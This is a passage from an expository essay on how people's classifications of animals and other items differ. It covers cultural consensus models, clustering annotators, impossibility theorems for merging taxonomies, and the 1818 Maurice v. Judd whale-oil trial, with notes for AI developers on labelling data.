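Anders and colleagues developed a version for answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, such as how dangerous a food is. Their model first converts each answer x to ln(x/(1 − x)), which turns 0.5 into zero and values near 0 or 1 into large negative or positive numbers. It then describes person i's answer to question k in two steps:

private judgement: Yᵢₖ = Tᵥₖ + error

reported answer: Xᵢₖ = aᵢYᵢₖ + bᵢ

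Here Tᵥₖ is the answer in key v, the person's key. The error tends to be larger for people who know the key less well and for harder questions. The other two quantities describe how the person uses the scale. A small aᵢ means she squeezes her answers together, and a positive bᵢ means she shifts them all upwards.

Anders and colleagues give the example of someone judging the danger from three kinds of Pacific fish after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. Suppose the dangers in the group's key are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A worried person with a = 0.75 and b = 1.5 would typically report about 0.46, 0.70 and 0.93. She agrees with the group about which fish are more dangerous, but each of her numbers is higher. A program that grouped people by their raw answers might assign her to a different culture.

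The researcher has to choose the number of keys before fitting this model. Anders and colleagues recommend trying several numbers and keeping the smallest one whose simulated answers have the same pattern of eigenvalues as the real ones. They tested this on artificial data with three keys, 20 people per key and 30 questions. Models with one or two keys failed the check. The model with three keys passed and assigned all 60 people correctly. A model with four keys also passed, but it assigned no one to the fourth key.

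They report that the method can recover groups of only six people who answer 30 questions. Those tests favour the model because they used artificial people who behaved exactly as it assumes. With real people, the check can miss small groups and groups whose keys largely overlap, for the same reasons that the test for a single scheme can.

*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extends the approach to ordered answers, such as "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) presents CCTpack, a software package for applying such models.

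### Predicting answers to new questions

In all these models, a key is a list of separate answers, so learning that a group considers salmon healthy doesn't help predict whether it considers trout healthy. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) replaces the list with a rule that also applies to items nobody has rated.

The rule relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words, sentences or pictures. Similar things usually have similar embeddings. Each group has its own set of weights, and the group's answer for item k is

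Tᵥₖ = φₖ · ωᵥ

where φₖ is the item's embedding and ωᵥ holds the weights of group v. To calculate the answer, the program multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from the items that group members have rated, then uses them to predict ratings of new items. If a group rates salmon and sardines as healthy, the model will probably predict a high rating for trout.

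Gürkan and Suchow also let the model estimate the number of groups. Its starting assumption resembles breaking a stick. The first group gets a random piece, the second gets a random piece of what is left, and so on. The length of each piece is that group's expected share of the people. The number of pieces isn't fixed, though the researchers set an upper limit, and the model counts only groups with at least one member.

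For large datasets, the paper proposes a faster procedure that begins with everyone in one group and estimates that group's key. If the person whose answers correlate least with the key falls below a set threshold, those answers become the first draft of a new key. The program then reassigns everyone and repeats until nobody falls below the threshold. A stricter threshold produces more groups, so the researcher who sets it partly decides how many cultures the procedure finds.

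Gürkan and Suchow tested the main model on 40 sets of ratings. In one set, 210 people rated the leadership of 293 individuals. In others, people rated jokes, the healthiness of foods, the riskiness of technologies and activities, and 33 qualities of computer-generated faces, such as how trustworthy or old they looked. The model learned from about four fifths of the items in each set and predicted ratings for the rest. The older model, with its separate answers, explained almost none of the variation in ratings of new items. With embeddings, the model explained an average of 33% using a single key and 41% using several keys.

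The model found more than one group in every dataset, and nearly five on average. But extra groups did not always improve its predictions:

| What people rated | Groups found | Variation explained with one key | With several keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 7 | 31% | 35% |
| Jokes | 12 | 27% | 27% |
| Healthiness of food (lay people) | 2 | 52% | 56% |
| Healthiness of food (experts) | 2 | 43% | 43% |
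| Trustworthiness of faces | 8 | 29% | 34% |
| Whether a face has long hair | 7 | 26% | 55% |

For hair, dividing people into groups doubled the variation the model could explain, possibly because people disagree about what counts as long. For jokes, 12 groups predicted new ratings no better than one. The number of groups can also be a misleading measure of how divided people are, because a group may have only one member. The model found two groups for judgements of age, for example, but almost everyone was in the same one. In 23 of the 40 datasets, at least half the people belonged to a single group.

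The number of groups also depended heavily on the model's other assumptions. Gürkan and Suchow removed parts of the model one at a time and refitted it to the leadership ratings. The model found one group when it no longer allowed people to differ in how widely they spread their answers over the scale, and ten when it no longer allowed for differences in competence. The complete model found six or seven (the paper gives both figures) and made the best predictions, which is a reason to prefer it. But it explained 35% of the variation, compared with 31% for the version with one group. Because one group fits the ratings almost as well as six or seven, the ratings are poor evidence that Americans hold six or seven different ideas of leadership.

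Embeddings come from texts and images that other people produced, so they may lack the distinctions that a particular group makes. If English texts rarely connect cassowaries with people, an embedding trained on them would give the model little basis for predicting how a Kalam hunter classifies the bird. When Gürkan and Suchow shuffled the embeddings among the items, the model could no longer predict anything, which shows how much it depends on them.

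### How many concepts of a finch?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked how many versions of an ordinary concept exist among people who speak the same language. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half to judge animals and half to judge politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They answered each question twice, and each time also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

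The researchers grouped people with a method called the Chinese restaurant process, which treats people as guests arriving one at a time at a restaurant and groups as tables. If n guests are already seated, the next one joins a table of m people with probability m/(n + 1) and starts a new table with probability 1/(n + 1). This favours a few large tables. The method then weighs this tendency against the answers, because people at the same table should answer alike. About 90 people judged each target, and the seating rule alone would put them at about five tables on average. But each person gave 36 answers, which should easily outweigh the rule.

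People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so the researchers set the method to allow about as much variation within a group as in one person's answers. The method found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

Marti and colleagues then estimated how many more versions they would find in the whole population. They borrowed a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species a forest contains from a sample of its animals. If a sample includes many species that appear only once, there are probably many others that it missed. In its basic form, the estimate is

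total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people form ten groups, four of which have one member and two of which have two, the estimate is about 14. Using a refined version of this formula, they concluded that at least 10 to 30 variants of common concepts exist.

A second experiment gave similar results with a different task. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether the animals and politicians had certain features. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. The researchers found between 6 and 11 groups for each animal. They acknowledge that some people may have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

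The study is good evidence that people's ideas of common animals differ in stable ways, but the number of variants is much less certain. Marti and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because a longer list of questions could reveal finer differences. But other features of the study push the estimate up. People answered the repeated questions in the same session, and Durstewitz, who used a similar check, warns that participants may remember their first answers. If so, the 88% consistency figure is too high, and the method will have put some people in separate groups because of answers they gave on a whim. The ecological formula then magnifies this error, because it relies on groups with one member, and a careless participant can easily end up alone in a group.

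The paper also reports that two different people agreed 50% of the time on average, and only 33% of the time for some targets. According to the paper, the average means two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a large group chooses between two options, the share of pairs that agree cannot fall much below 50%, even if the group is evenly split. Since 33% is well below that, the reported figures must measure something else, and they are not directly comparable with the 88%.

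The study's questions asked what a finch is similar to, not whether a bird was a finch, and the Itza' had shown that people can understand "similar" in many ways. Two people who would pick out the same birds as finches could still end up in different groups because one compares animals by size and the other by habitat. That difference would matter to a system that recommends similar animals, but not to one that labels photographs of finches.

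Participants generally expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Their guesses were higher only for the questions with the most agreement. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. Annotators who interpret a word unusually are therefore unlikely to warn a developer, since they don't know their interpretation is unusual.

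### Measuring how far people share a meaning

Counting groups requires assigning people to separate groups. Several researchers have instead tried to measure how close people's meanings are. Durstewitz describes earlier studies that compared how individuals use words on Reddit, and others that compared the words people associate with a term. The first kind of study has difficulty separating what people mean from the subjects they discuss, and the second loses the relations between words that a full sentence would express.

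Durstewitz asked 125 people to define nine words, including "plant", "jacket" and "chess", in 100 to 150 characters. A program turned each definition into an embedding and calculated the distance between every pair of definitions of the same word. A word's sharedness, which is one minus the average distance, ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket". In all three families of words, the broadest term had the lowest score. These scores look high partly because even definitions of unrelated things score well above zero in practice. By the same calculation, definitions of a rose and a jacket would have a sharedness of about 0.67.

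A second measure, idiosyncrasy, is the share of the variation in these distances that comes from particular people whose definitions are unusually close to or far from everyone else's. It ranged from 65% to 73%. This measure can't detect two equal camps. If half the participants defined "fish" by gills and half by living in water, each person would be close to one half and far from the other, so nobody would stand out.

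Durstewitz also tested whether a person's definition predicts which of two descriptions they consider more typical, such as an oak or an orchid for "plant". Predictions based on the person's own definition were right 63% of the time, compared with 61% for a different participant's definition and 50% for guessing. The definitions contain some information about personal meanings, but too little to customise a system for one user. About four fifths of the participants were not native English speakers, so some of the differences may reflect their command of English.

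### Groups from answers and groups from labels

The Wisconsin researchers compared groups that already had names, while Gürkan and Suchow grouped people by their answers. The two approaches can divide the same people differently. Gürkan and Suchow found no clear correspondence between their leadership groups and the participants' demographic details. They relied on a chart of only 210 people in six or seven groups, which could have revealed only strong patterns. Marti and colleagues also found several groups for every animal among people who all lived in the United States, so grouping them by nationality alone would have hidden that variation.

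Ethnic labels can also suggest the wrong similarities. *Why Folkbiology Matters* (Medin, Ross and colleagues, 2006) describes three peoples who live in the same Guatemalan forest. The Q'eqchi' Maya, who had moved there, did more damage to the forest than Spanish-speaking Ladino immigrants did, although the Itza' Maya generally believed the opposite. The Ladinos had learned a good deal from the Itza' about looking after the forest, and the Q'eqchi' had not. A dataset that recorded both the Itza' and the Q'eqchi' as "Maya" would have concealed this.

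People's beliefs about another group are also a poor guide. In Wisconsin, Menominee and European American experts shared most of their knowledge and values about fishing, but the European Americans in particular believed that the groups were very different. Marti's participants made the opposite error, assuming that unnamed strangers agreed with them. The studies asked about different things, but they suggest that people expect too much agreement from others in general and too little from a group they regard as foreign. A developer has to collect answers from both groups to learn whether they classify things differently.

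Labels still have practical advantages. A system may have a new user's language or region before the user has answered any questions, but it can't group users by their answers until they have given some. Labels also make subtle differences easier to find. Medin and colleagues had to compare only two groups they had already identified. A program that searched every possible division of 32 people might not have distinguished the Menominee pattern from noise.

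But a group label describes a tendency that not every member shares. Eleven of the 16 Menominee experts mentioned rivers, streams, lakes or ponds when explaining their groups, compared with two of the 16 majority-culture experts. Someone who guessed from ethnicity which experts mentioned them would be wrong about seven of the 32. An AI system that used ethnicity to predict how each user classifies fish would make the same sort of mistake.

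### How grouping goes wrong

A clustering program may find too many groups when people differ by degree. Suppose everyone compares animals by both size and habitat, but the weight people give to size varies smoothly from 10% to 90%. There are no natural groups here, but the program may still divide the range into several. The method that Marti and colleagues used cannot represent such gradual differences. Researchers can guard against this error by forming the groups from some of the questions and checking whether the groups improve predictions of people's answers to the rest. The 12 groups in the jokes dataset would fail this check.

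Sometimes the groups reflect how people answer rather than what they believe. In the second Wisconsin experiment, Medin and colleagues looked for agreement about which fish help each other. The first eigenvalue was 15 times the second, suggesting a strong consensus. But most people reported few such cases. Two people who each report mutual help for 10% of the pairs will match on 82% of them even if they choose the pairs at random, because both will usually say no. After the researchers corrected for each person's overall tendency to say yes or no, the ratio fell to 1.2 and the apparent consensus disappeared. The Menominee also tended to see more connections of any kind between fish, but in this case a significant difference between the groups remained after the same correction.

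Even models that allow for such habits can't always separate them from beliefs. Anders and colleagues have to fix the average shift in each group at zero, because their model otherwise couldn't distinguish a group that gives high ratings out of habit from one that believes high ratings are right. If everyone in a group shares the habit, the model will treat it as part of the group's answer key.

Gürkan and Suchow may have run into this problem in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024). They applied a model with several keys to a survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions, including how responsible various uses of AI are. The model found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The smallest group was consistently more positive than the others, and the group of 218 more negative. The groups may differ in their enthusiasm for AI, or they may use the answer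 scale differently. Even a real difference in enthusiasm would not show that they classify uses of AI differently. Two people can rank the uses in the same order, from package delivery to deepfakes, and draw the line between responsible and irresponsible in different places. A developer can check for this by correlating the groups' keys. A correlation close to 1 means the groups order the items in nearly the same way.

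The assumption that each person has one key can also be wrong. In their study of bleeding after birth in Bangladesh, Hruschka and colleagues asked whether there was more than one set of beliefs and, separately, how far each person drew on each set, since people can learn from experience, from relatives and at school. A woman might explain the causes of bleeding as a traditional birth attendant would and its treatment as a trained one would. A model that assigns her only one key would count half her answers as mistakes, whichever key it used. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge this limitation, noting that people may follow one norm in one setting and another elsewhere.

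The task can determine which scheme a person uses, as the fishing experts show. Majority-culture experts mostly sorted fish by kinship and value when the researchers asked what goes together by nature, and by habitat when they asked which fish live together. A developer who used only the first task to assign these experts to permanent groups might build a system that withholds habitat-based answers from people who know the habitats well and could use them. The developer could avoid this by giving some of the same people both tasks. People who switch easily between schemes need a system that recognises which scheme a question calls for, rather than one that assigns them to a group.

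## Why several taxonomies cannot always be merged into one

A developer who finds several schemes in a set of answers may want to merge them into one that takes account of everybody. The obvious method is to vote on whether each pair of items belongs together. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena sort a whale, a shark and a cow. Ruth puts the whale with the shark because both live in the sea. Omar puts the whale with the cow because both are mammals. Lena puts all three together as large animals.

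| Do they go together? | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and shark | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Whale and cow | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shark and cow | no | no | yes | no |

The majority groups the whale with the shark and with the cow, but keeps the shark and the cow apart. No classification can do that, even though each person's answers are consistent. Weighting the votes by competence doesn't solve the problem unless one person outweighs all the others combined.

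### Voting on pairs

One possible repair is to put the shark with the cow because both go with the whale. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) show the problem with this in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*. Suppose Ruth and Omar change their minds and keep all three animals apart, while Lena still groups them all. The vote is now two to one against grouping any pair, so the animals end up in three separate groups. The shark and the cow have been separated even though nobody changed their opinion about that pair. Their classification depended on what people thought about the whale. It also depended on the researcher including the whale, since without it the vote would have separated them from the start.

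Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, worked out which rules avoid both problems. They consider rules that meet these conditions:

- The result is always a classification, whatever classifications people submit.
- Whether two items go together depends only on what people think about those two items. This is the independence condition.
- If everyone puts two items together, the rule does too, and if everyone separates them, so does the rule. This is the unanimity condition.

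With three or more items, the only such rules are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of people decides, and two items are grouped only if everyone in the set groups them. The set can be one person, who is then a dictator, or it can be everyone, in which case anyone can separate any two items. Suppose 30 people are all in the set, and each independently has a 95% chance of grouping two kinds of oak. All 30 will group them only 21% of the time, so the merged taxonomy will usually separate them.

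*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) gives a short proof that follows the same pattern as the whale example. Call a set of people a winning coalition for a pair of animals if the rule groups the pair when exactly those people do. A coalition that wins on one pair wins on every pair. Suppose a coalition wins on the whale and the shark, and that everyone groups the shark with the cow, but only the coalition's members add the whale. The rule must group the whale with the shark, because the coalition wins on that pair, and the shark with the cow, because everyone agrees. It must therefore group the whale with the cow, though only the coalition does so.

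The people who belong to both of two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition. Suppose Ruth and Lena can win together, and so can Omar and Lena. With the answers in the table, the rule must group the whale with the shark and with the cow, and therefore the shark with the cow. Only Lena grouped those two, so Lena can win alone. If any two of the three people could win, the same argument would show that Ruth could also win alone. But a coalition of just Ruth and a coalition of just Lena have no members in common, so the rule would group animals that nobody thought belonged together, which unanimity forbids. In a larger group, repeatedly taking overlaps leaves one smallest winning coalition, whose members are the oligarchs.

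Endriss and Grandi add that a classification with every item in its own group is useless. If each person puts at least two items together and the rule must do so too, only dictatorships remain, because two oligarchs such as Ruth and Omar may have no pair that both of them put together. Endriss and Grandi conclude that no useful method of combining clusterings can treat each pair separately.

A developer who accepts occasional inconsistent results gains few additional rules to choose from, as Filmus (2026) proves in *Classification aggregation*. For any number of people, a rule that decides pair by pair and is nearly always consistent must either behave almost like an oligarchy or almost always separate some pair, whatever people think. But Filmus assumes that people choose their classifications independently and at random, with every classification possible. Real informants usually agree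 far more than that, so a majority vote may work well on their answers even though it fails on random ones.

Labels that depend on one another can cause the same trouble. Suppose the instructions define an insult as a comment that is demeaning and aimed at a person. One annotator thinks a comment is both. Another thinks it is demeaning but not aimed at anyone, and a third thinks it is aimed at someone but not demeaning. By majority vote, the comment is demeaning, is aimed at a person, and is not an insult. Filmus describes earlier work showing that here too, only oligarchies can decide each question separately, respect unanimity and always follow the definition. The developer could ask only about the two components and derive the insult label from them, but would then label this comment an insult when two of the three annotators think it isn't one.

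### Voting on named categories

Annotators often choose from a list of named categories instead of comparing pairs. Maniquet and Mongin (2016) studied this case in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, assuming that each person must use every category and that the merged classification must too. A majority vote on each item can leave a category empty. Suppose three people sort a robin, a whale, a dolphin and a seal into birds, fish and mammals. They all call the robin a bird, but each calls a different sea animal a fish and the other two mammals. Every sea animal is then a mammal by two votes to one, and the fish category is empty.

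Maniquet and Mongin prove that with three or more categories, only a dictatorship can always fill every category and satisfy unanimity and independence. Unanimity means that an item goes into a category if everyone puts it there, and independence means that an item's category depends only on where people put that item.

*Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) replaces unanimity with the weaker requirement that each item can end up in any category under some set of answers. It shows that if there are more items than categories, every rule that meets the conditions still copies one person, although it may swap the names of the categories, for instance by calling all of that person's fish mammals and all of their mammals fish.

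Their proof, applied here to a rule that respects unanimity, shows where the dictator comes from. Imagine that everyone calls the seal a mammal, and then people change their answer to "fish" one at a time. At some point the result changes too. Call the person who tips it Dina, and consider these answers:

| Animal | People before Dina | Dina | People after Dina | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | bird | bird | bird | bird |
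| Seal | fish | fish | mammal | fish |
| Dolphin | mammal | fish | fish | fish |
| Whale | anything | mammal | anything | mammal |

Dina's change of answer has just switched the result for the seal from mammal to fish. The answers about the dolphin are the exact opposite of those about the seal just before that change. Opposite answers must give opposite results, because if everyone called the robin and the whale birds, the seal and the dolphin would have to fill the other two categories between them. The seal was a mammal before Dina's change, so the dolphin is a fish. That leaves only the whale to fill the mammal category, so Dina's answer makes the whale a mammal even if everyone else disagrees. Similar arguments cover the other animals and categories.

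The requirement to fill every category is the easiest to give up. Maniquet and Mongin justify it in an earlier version of their work, *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results* (2014), with cases such as a draft board that must send conscripts to every service. It makes much less sense for photographs of animals, since a set may contain no fish. If categories can be empty, a separate vote on each item satisfies both unanimity and independence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject majority labels for photographs, though there may be other reasons.

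Even when every category needs a member, a developer can often avoid the problem. Filmus shows that a rule that decides each item separately and always fills every category must either be a dictatorship or assign at least one item to each category in advance. A developer could permanently label a herring as a fish, a cow as a mammal and a robin as a bird, and let people vote on everything else. This would override a unanimous vote only if everyone rejected one of the fixed labels, which is unlikely if the developer chooses clear cases.

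Giving up independence is difficult in practice. Cailloux and colleagues describe a rule that picks the whole classification that the most people submitted and breaks ties using a fixed order. This works for short lists. But if people sort 44 fish, as the experts in Wisconsin did, two people will rarely submit the same classification, so the tie-breaking order will usually decide the result.

Some ties are unavoidable. In the robin example, the three sea animals have the same pattern of support, so a rule that treated all people alike and all animals alike would have to put them in one category, leaving another empty. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues prove in *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation* that, with at least three categories and more items than categories, no rule can treat all people alike and all items alike while filling every category if the number of people is divisible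 by at least one whole number from two up to the number of items. Their proof doesn't use independence.

Deferring to experts on particular items can also leave a category empty. Suppose people sort a whale, a seal and a cow into fish and mammals, with one expert deciding about the whale and another about the seal. The whale expert calls the whale a mammal and the seal a fish, and the seal expert says the reverse. Everyone calls the cow a mammal. Following each expert on their own animal leaves the fish category empty, though both experts think one of the animals is a fish. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (Fioravanti, 2024) proves that this kind of expert control always conflicts with unanimity when every category must have a member.

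Another option is to let an animal belong partly to several categories. In *Continuous Classification Aggregation*, Meng (2025) reports a result by Fioravanti that similar conditions then lead to a weighted average of people's answers instead of a dictatorship, and extends it to very large populations. With equal weights, each sea animal in the robin example would be one third fish and two thirds mammal. A system could report those fractions, but if it had to choose one label for each animal, it would call all three mammals, leaving the fish category empty again.

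### When people classify one another

Kasher and Rubinstein consider groups whose members have opinions about who belongs. Membership can matter legally: Israel's Law of Return requires someone to determine who is a Jew, and if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, someone must determine who is a Sikh. Kasher and Rubinstein call a member of any such group a "J" and show that different conditions lead to very different rules for deciding who is a J.

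They first look for a rule that meets five conditions:

- If everyone agrees about whether a person is a J, the rule follows them.
- Two people in exactly the same position get the same result.
- A person who is a J does not lose that status by gaining a supporter, and a person who is not a J does not become one by losing a supporter.
- A person's status depends only on people's opinions about that person and on who else is a J.
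- If anyone considers themselves a J, the group is not empty, and if anyone considers themselves not a J, the group does not include everyone.

Only self-identification satisfies all five, so a person is a J exactly when they say they are.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees that some people are Js and some aren't, and the result must include both. Self-identification can fail here, because each person might claim to be a J while denying that someone else is, which would make everyone a J. If the rule must also respect consensus and decide each person's status only from opinions about that person, the only possible rules are dictatorships. If people divide society into any number of unnamed groups, the conditions lead to the oligarchies that Fishburn and Rubinstein found.

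Kasher had earlier proposed a method that starts with the people whom everyone accepts, adds anyone whom one of them accepts, and continues until there is nobody left to add. Suppose four people hold these views:

| Person | Considers these people Js |
|---|---|
| Ida | Ida, Karim |
| Karim | Ida, Karim, Lars |
| Lars | Ida |
| Mona | Ida, Mona |

Kasher's method starts with Ida, adds Karim because Ida accepts him, and then adds Lars because Karim accepts him, even though Lars says he isn't a J. It excludes Mona, who says she is. Self-identification gives Ida, Karim and Mona, while a majority vote gives only Ida.

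Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise. Anyone who rejects self-identification can look for the condition they disagree with, though the analysis doesn't show that self-identification is right. Researchers who compare the categories of different peoples also have to decide first who belongs to each people. Craven (2023, *Theory and Decision*) notes that censuses often record only how people describe themselves, and that critics of self-description therefore reject conclusions drawn from them. Anyone who publishes a dataset that labels its annotators by ethnicity should state whether the annotators chose the labels themselves.

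### Averaging the distances

Instead of voting, researchers who study folk taxonomies usually average the distances between items in people's sortings, as López and colleagues did with mammals, and give the averages to a clustering program. The program joins the two closest items into a group, then keeps joining the closest items or groups until everything is in one tree. This always produces a taxonomy, but it gives up independence because each join depends on all the distances.

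Suppose the distance between two animals is 0 when a person puts them in the same group and 1 when they put them in different groups. Averaged over Ruth, Omar and Lena, the distance is 1/3 from the whale to the shark, 1/3 from the whale to the cow, and 2/3 from the shark to the cow. The first two distances are tied, so the program may join whichever pair comes first in its list. The order in which someone typed in the animals would then determine whether the whale goes with the shark or the cow.

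Averaging can also produce a taxonomy that nobody holds. Suppose four people sort a whale, a seal, a shark and a cow:

- Person 1 joins the whale and the shark, then adds the seal, then the cow.
- Person 2 joins the whale and the cow, then adds the seal, then the shark.
- Person 3 joins the seal and the shark, then adds the whale, then the cow.
- Person 4 joins the seal and the cow, then adds the whale, then the shark.

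The distance between two animals is the step at which a person first puts them in the same group.

| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and seal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whale and shark | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Whale and cow | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Seal and shark | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Seal and cow | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Shark and cow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

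The program joins the whale and the seal first, although none of the four people did. That may be a fair compromise, since nobody thinks the two animals are very far apart. But a chatbot that used the tree to describe their beliefs would be wrong about all four people.

A researcher can detect this problem by correlating each person's distances with those in the merged tree. If the program breaks the next tie by adding the shark before the cow, the correlation is 0.7 for persons 1 and 3 but −0.2 for persons 2 and 4. The problem was less of a concern for López and colleagues because people within each of their groups largely agreed.

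A developer who needs a taxonomy that somebody actually holds can use the taxonomy of the person whose distances are closest to everyone else's. Endriss and Grandi call such methods representative-voter rules. Different answers could lead to a different choice of person, so the person chosen isn't a dictator.

Another option is to vote on whole groups. *A Characterization of Majority Rule for Hierarchies* (2008) describes majority rule as a popular way to combine layered classifications. It keeps every group that appears in more than half of people's taxonomies. Any two groups it keeps must appear together in at least one person's taxonomy, so either one contains the other or they don't overlap, and the result is always consistent. When people disagree a lot, though, majority rule keeps few groups. In the example with four people, the only group of more than one animal that a majority shares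 is the one containing all four animals.

### When merging works

The impossibility theorems apply to rules that must work for every possible combination of answers, so they don't show that merging will fail for a particular set of people. For instance, if more than half of the people submit the same classification, a majority vote on each pair of items will reproduce it. A developer can run the vote and check whether the result is consistent.

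*Domain Restrictions in the Aggregation of Classifications* (Craven, 2023) finds few ways to guarantee consistent results from majority rule by limiting how people may disagree. In a framework that combines conditions on single items and on pairs, majority rule works only if each item is eligible for at most two categories. A whale could be eligible for both fish and mammal, for example, but not for a third category.

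Merging is easier when everyone puts the items in the same order and disagrees only about where to draw the lines. Craven (2024), in *Aggregation of ranked categories*, shows that a majority vote on each boundary then works for any number of ranked categories. Suppose three people grade comments from 0 to 10 for offensiveness. One person's "moderate" category runs from 2 to 6, another's from 4 to 9, and a third's from 5 to 7. Majority voting puts the boundaries at 4 and 7. This range is coherent and close to what each person meant, although nobody chose it. LiCalzi and Yasar (2026), in *Vocabulary aggregation*, study a similar case in which each word covers part of an ordered scale and people can have different numbers of words. They show that, under a suitable restriction on people's preferences, nobody can gain by misreporting their vocabulary.

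Whales, sharks and cows have no such order, because people compare them by habitat, descent and size. But the theorems don't require a single taxonomy. In the example with four people, persons 1 and 3 both leave the cow until last, and persons 2 and 4 both leave the shark until last. Averaging each pair separately gives two trees, and however the program breaks ties, each tree is one that somebody in the pair holds.

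## Deciding whose categories should govern a given use

Keeping two trees avoids a merged one that nobody holds, but a developer still has to choose which tree to use for a particular task. A New York jury faced this kind of choice in December 1818, when it had to decide in Maurice v. Judd whether whale oil was fish oil.

### A whale in court

The New York legislature ordered inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all the fish oil on sale in the state. Anyone who avoided the inspection owed $25 a barrel. As the Historical Society of the New York Courts recounts in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil that no inspector had seen. When the inspector, James Maurice, demanded the penalty, Judd refused to pay, arguing that a whale is not a fish. The law was meant to protect the public from contaminated oil, though Dupré calls the case a dispute over a tax.

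The historian D. Graham Burnett wrote a book about the trial. In a later summary, Burnett (2009) describes four kinds of people whom New Yorkers considered knowledgeable about whales: ordinary citizens, naturalists, whalemen and fishermen, and merchants who dealt in whale and fish products. Each group had a plausible account of what a whale was that suited its work.

Judd's main witness was Samuel Mitchill, a naturalist and former US senator, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". His main grounds were milk, live birth, lungs and a horizontal tail, according to *Trying Leviathan*, Anderson's (2010) review of Burnett's book. Mitchill was still arguing the point in an 1820 letter, which appears in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018). After a whaling crew killed a right whale near Sandy Hook, he urged visitors to look at its eyelids, which fish don't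 have, and at its flippers, which contain the bones of an arm and an imperfect hand.

Maurice's lawyers, William Sampson and a Mr Anthon, did not dispute the zoology. According to Lateral Magazine's *When Whales Were Fish*, Anthon told the jury to read the law by "common and popular usage" and not by the opinions of naturalists. A leather dealer named Losee Van Ostrand testified that "fish oil" meant all marine oil, including whale oil. Another witness knew of fraud in whale oil and thought inspection would stop it. Mitchill replied that businessmen treated whale oil and fish oil differently, so the evidence about trade usage was mixed.

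The law was so new that its promoters could testify about what they had meant by it. Gideon Lee, a tanner, first called for it. Tanners used a lot of fish oil in working hides, and he said he had meant the law to cover whale oil. Peter Sharpe, the legislator who got the law passed, had meant to leave whale oil out. Anderson concludes that the dispute was really between people who sold whale oil and people who bought fish oil.

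The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the judge, Richard Riker, put off his decision because the legislature was considering a bill on inspection. The bill passed and limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker reasoned that the legislature would not have needed to exclude whale oil unless the old law had covered it, and he refused the new trial. His reasoning was weak, because a legislature may also rewrite a law to correct a court that has misread it. Maurice then resigned, since the job was no longer worth much. Without learning anything new about whales, a jury had put whale oil under the inspection law and a legislature had removed it.

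### Could a scheme be too foreign to understand?

The two sides in the courtroom understood each other. Mitchill knew what a tanner meant by fish oil, and Maurice's lawyers knew what a mammal was. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that no sense can be made of the idea, held by some philosophers and linguists, that conceptual schemes can differ so deeply that people who hold one can't understand the other. If schemes could differ that deeply, nobody could compare them, and a developer would have no reasonable way to choose between them.

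He starts by linking schemes to languages. People who speak different languages can share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so a completely different scheme would belong to a language we could not translate. But then we would have no reason to think it was a language. To treat a sound as an assertion, we have to suppose that the speaker has a certain belief and intends to express it. We can't credit people with complicated beliefs, such as the belief that perseverance keeps honour bright, unless we can translate what they say. So any good evidence that they were speaking would also help us begin to translate them.

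An interpreter would not help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells us he translates Plutonian every day. We would have to ask whether we had understood the Saturnian word for "translate".

Davidson rejects the view that a scheme is whatever fits a people's experience, whether or not outsiders can translate it. As Wang (2009) explains in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, Davidson argues that saying a scheme fits the evidence only means that it is true. A foreign scheme would then be largely true but impossible to translate, and he holds that we can't make sense of truth apart from translation.

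Davidson accepts that languages differ in smaller ways, and that something easy to say in one may be hard to say in another. But people can explain these differences in a language they already speak. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that Hopi could not be matched with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The Tongan word *ika*, which covers whales but not eels, is an example of a small difference. An English speaker can learn what it covers in a minute because she and a Tongan speaker agree about nearly everything else, including what whales and eels look like.

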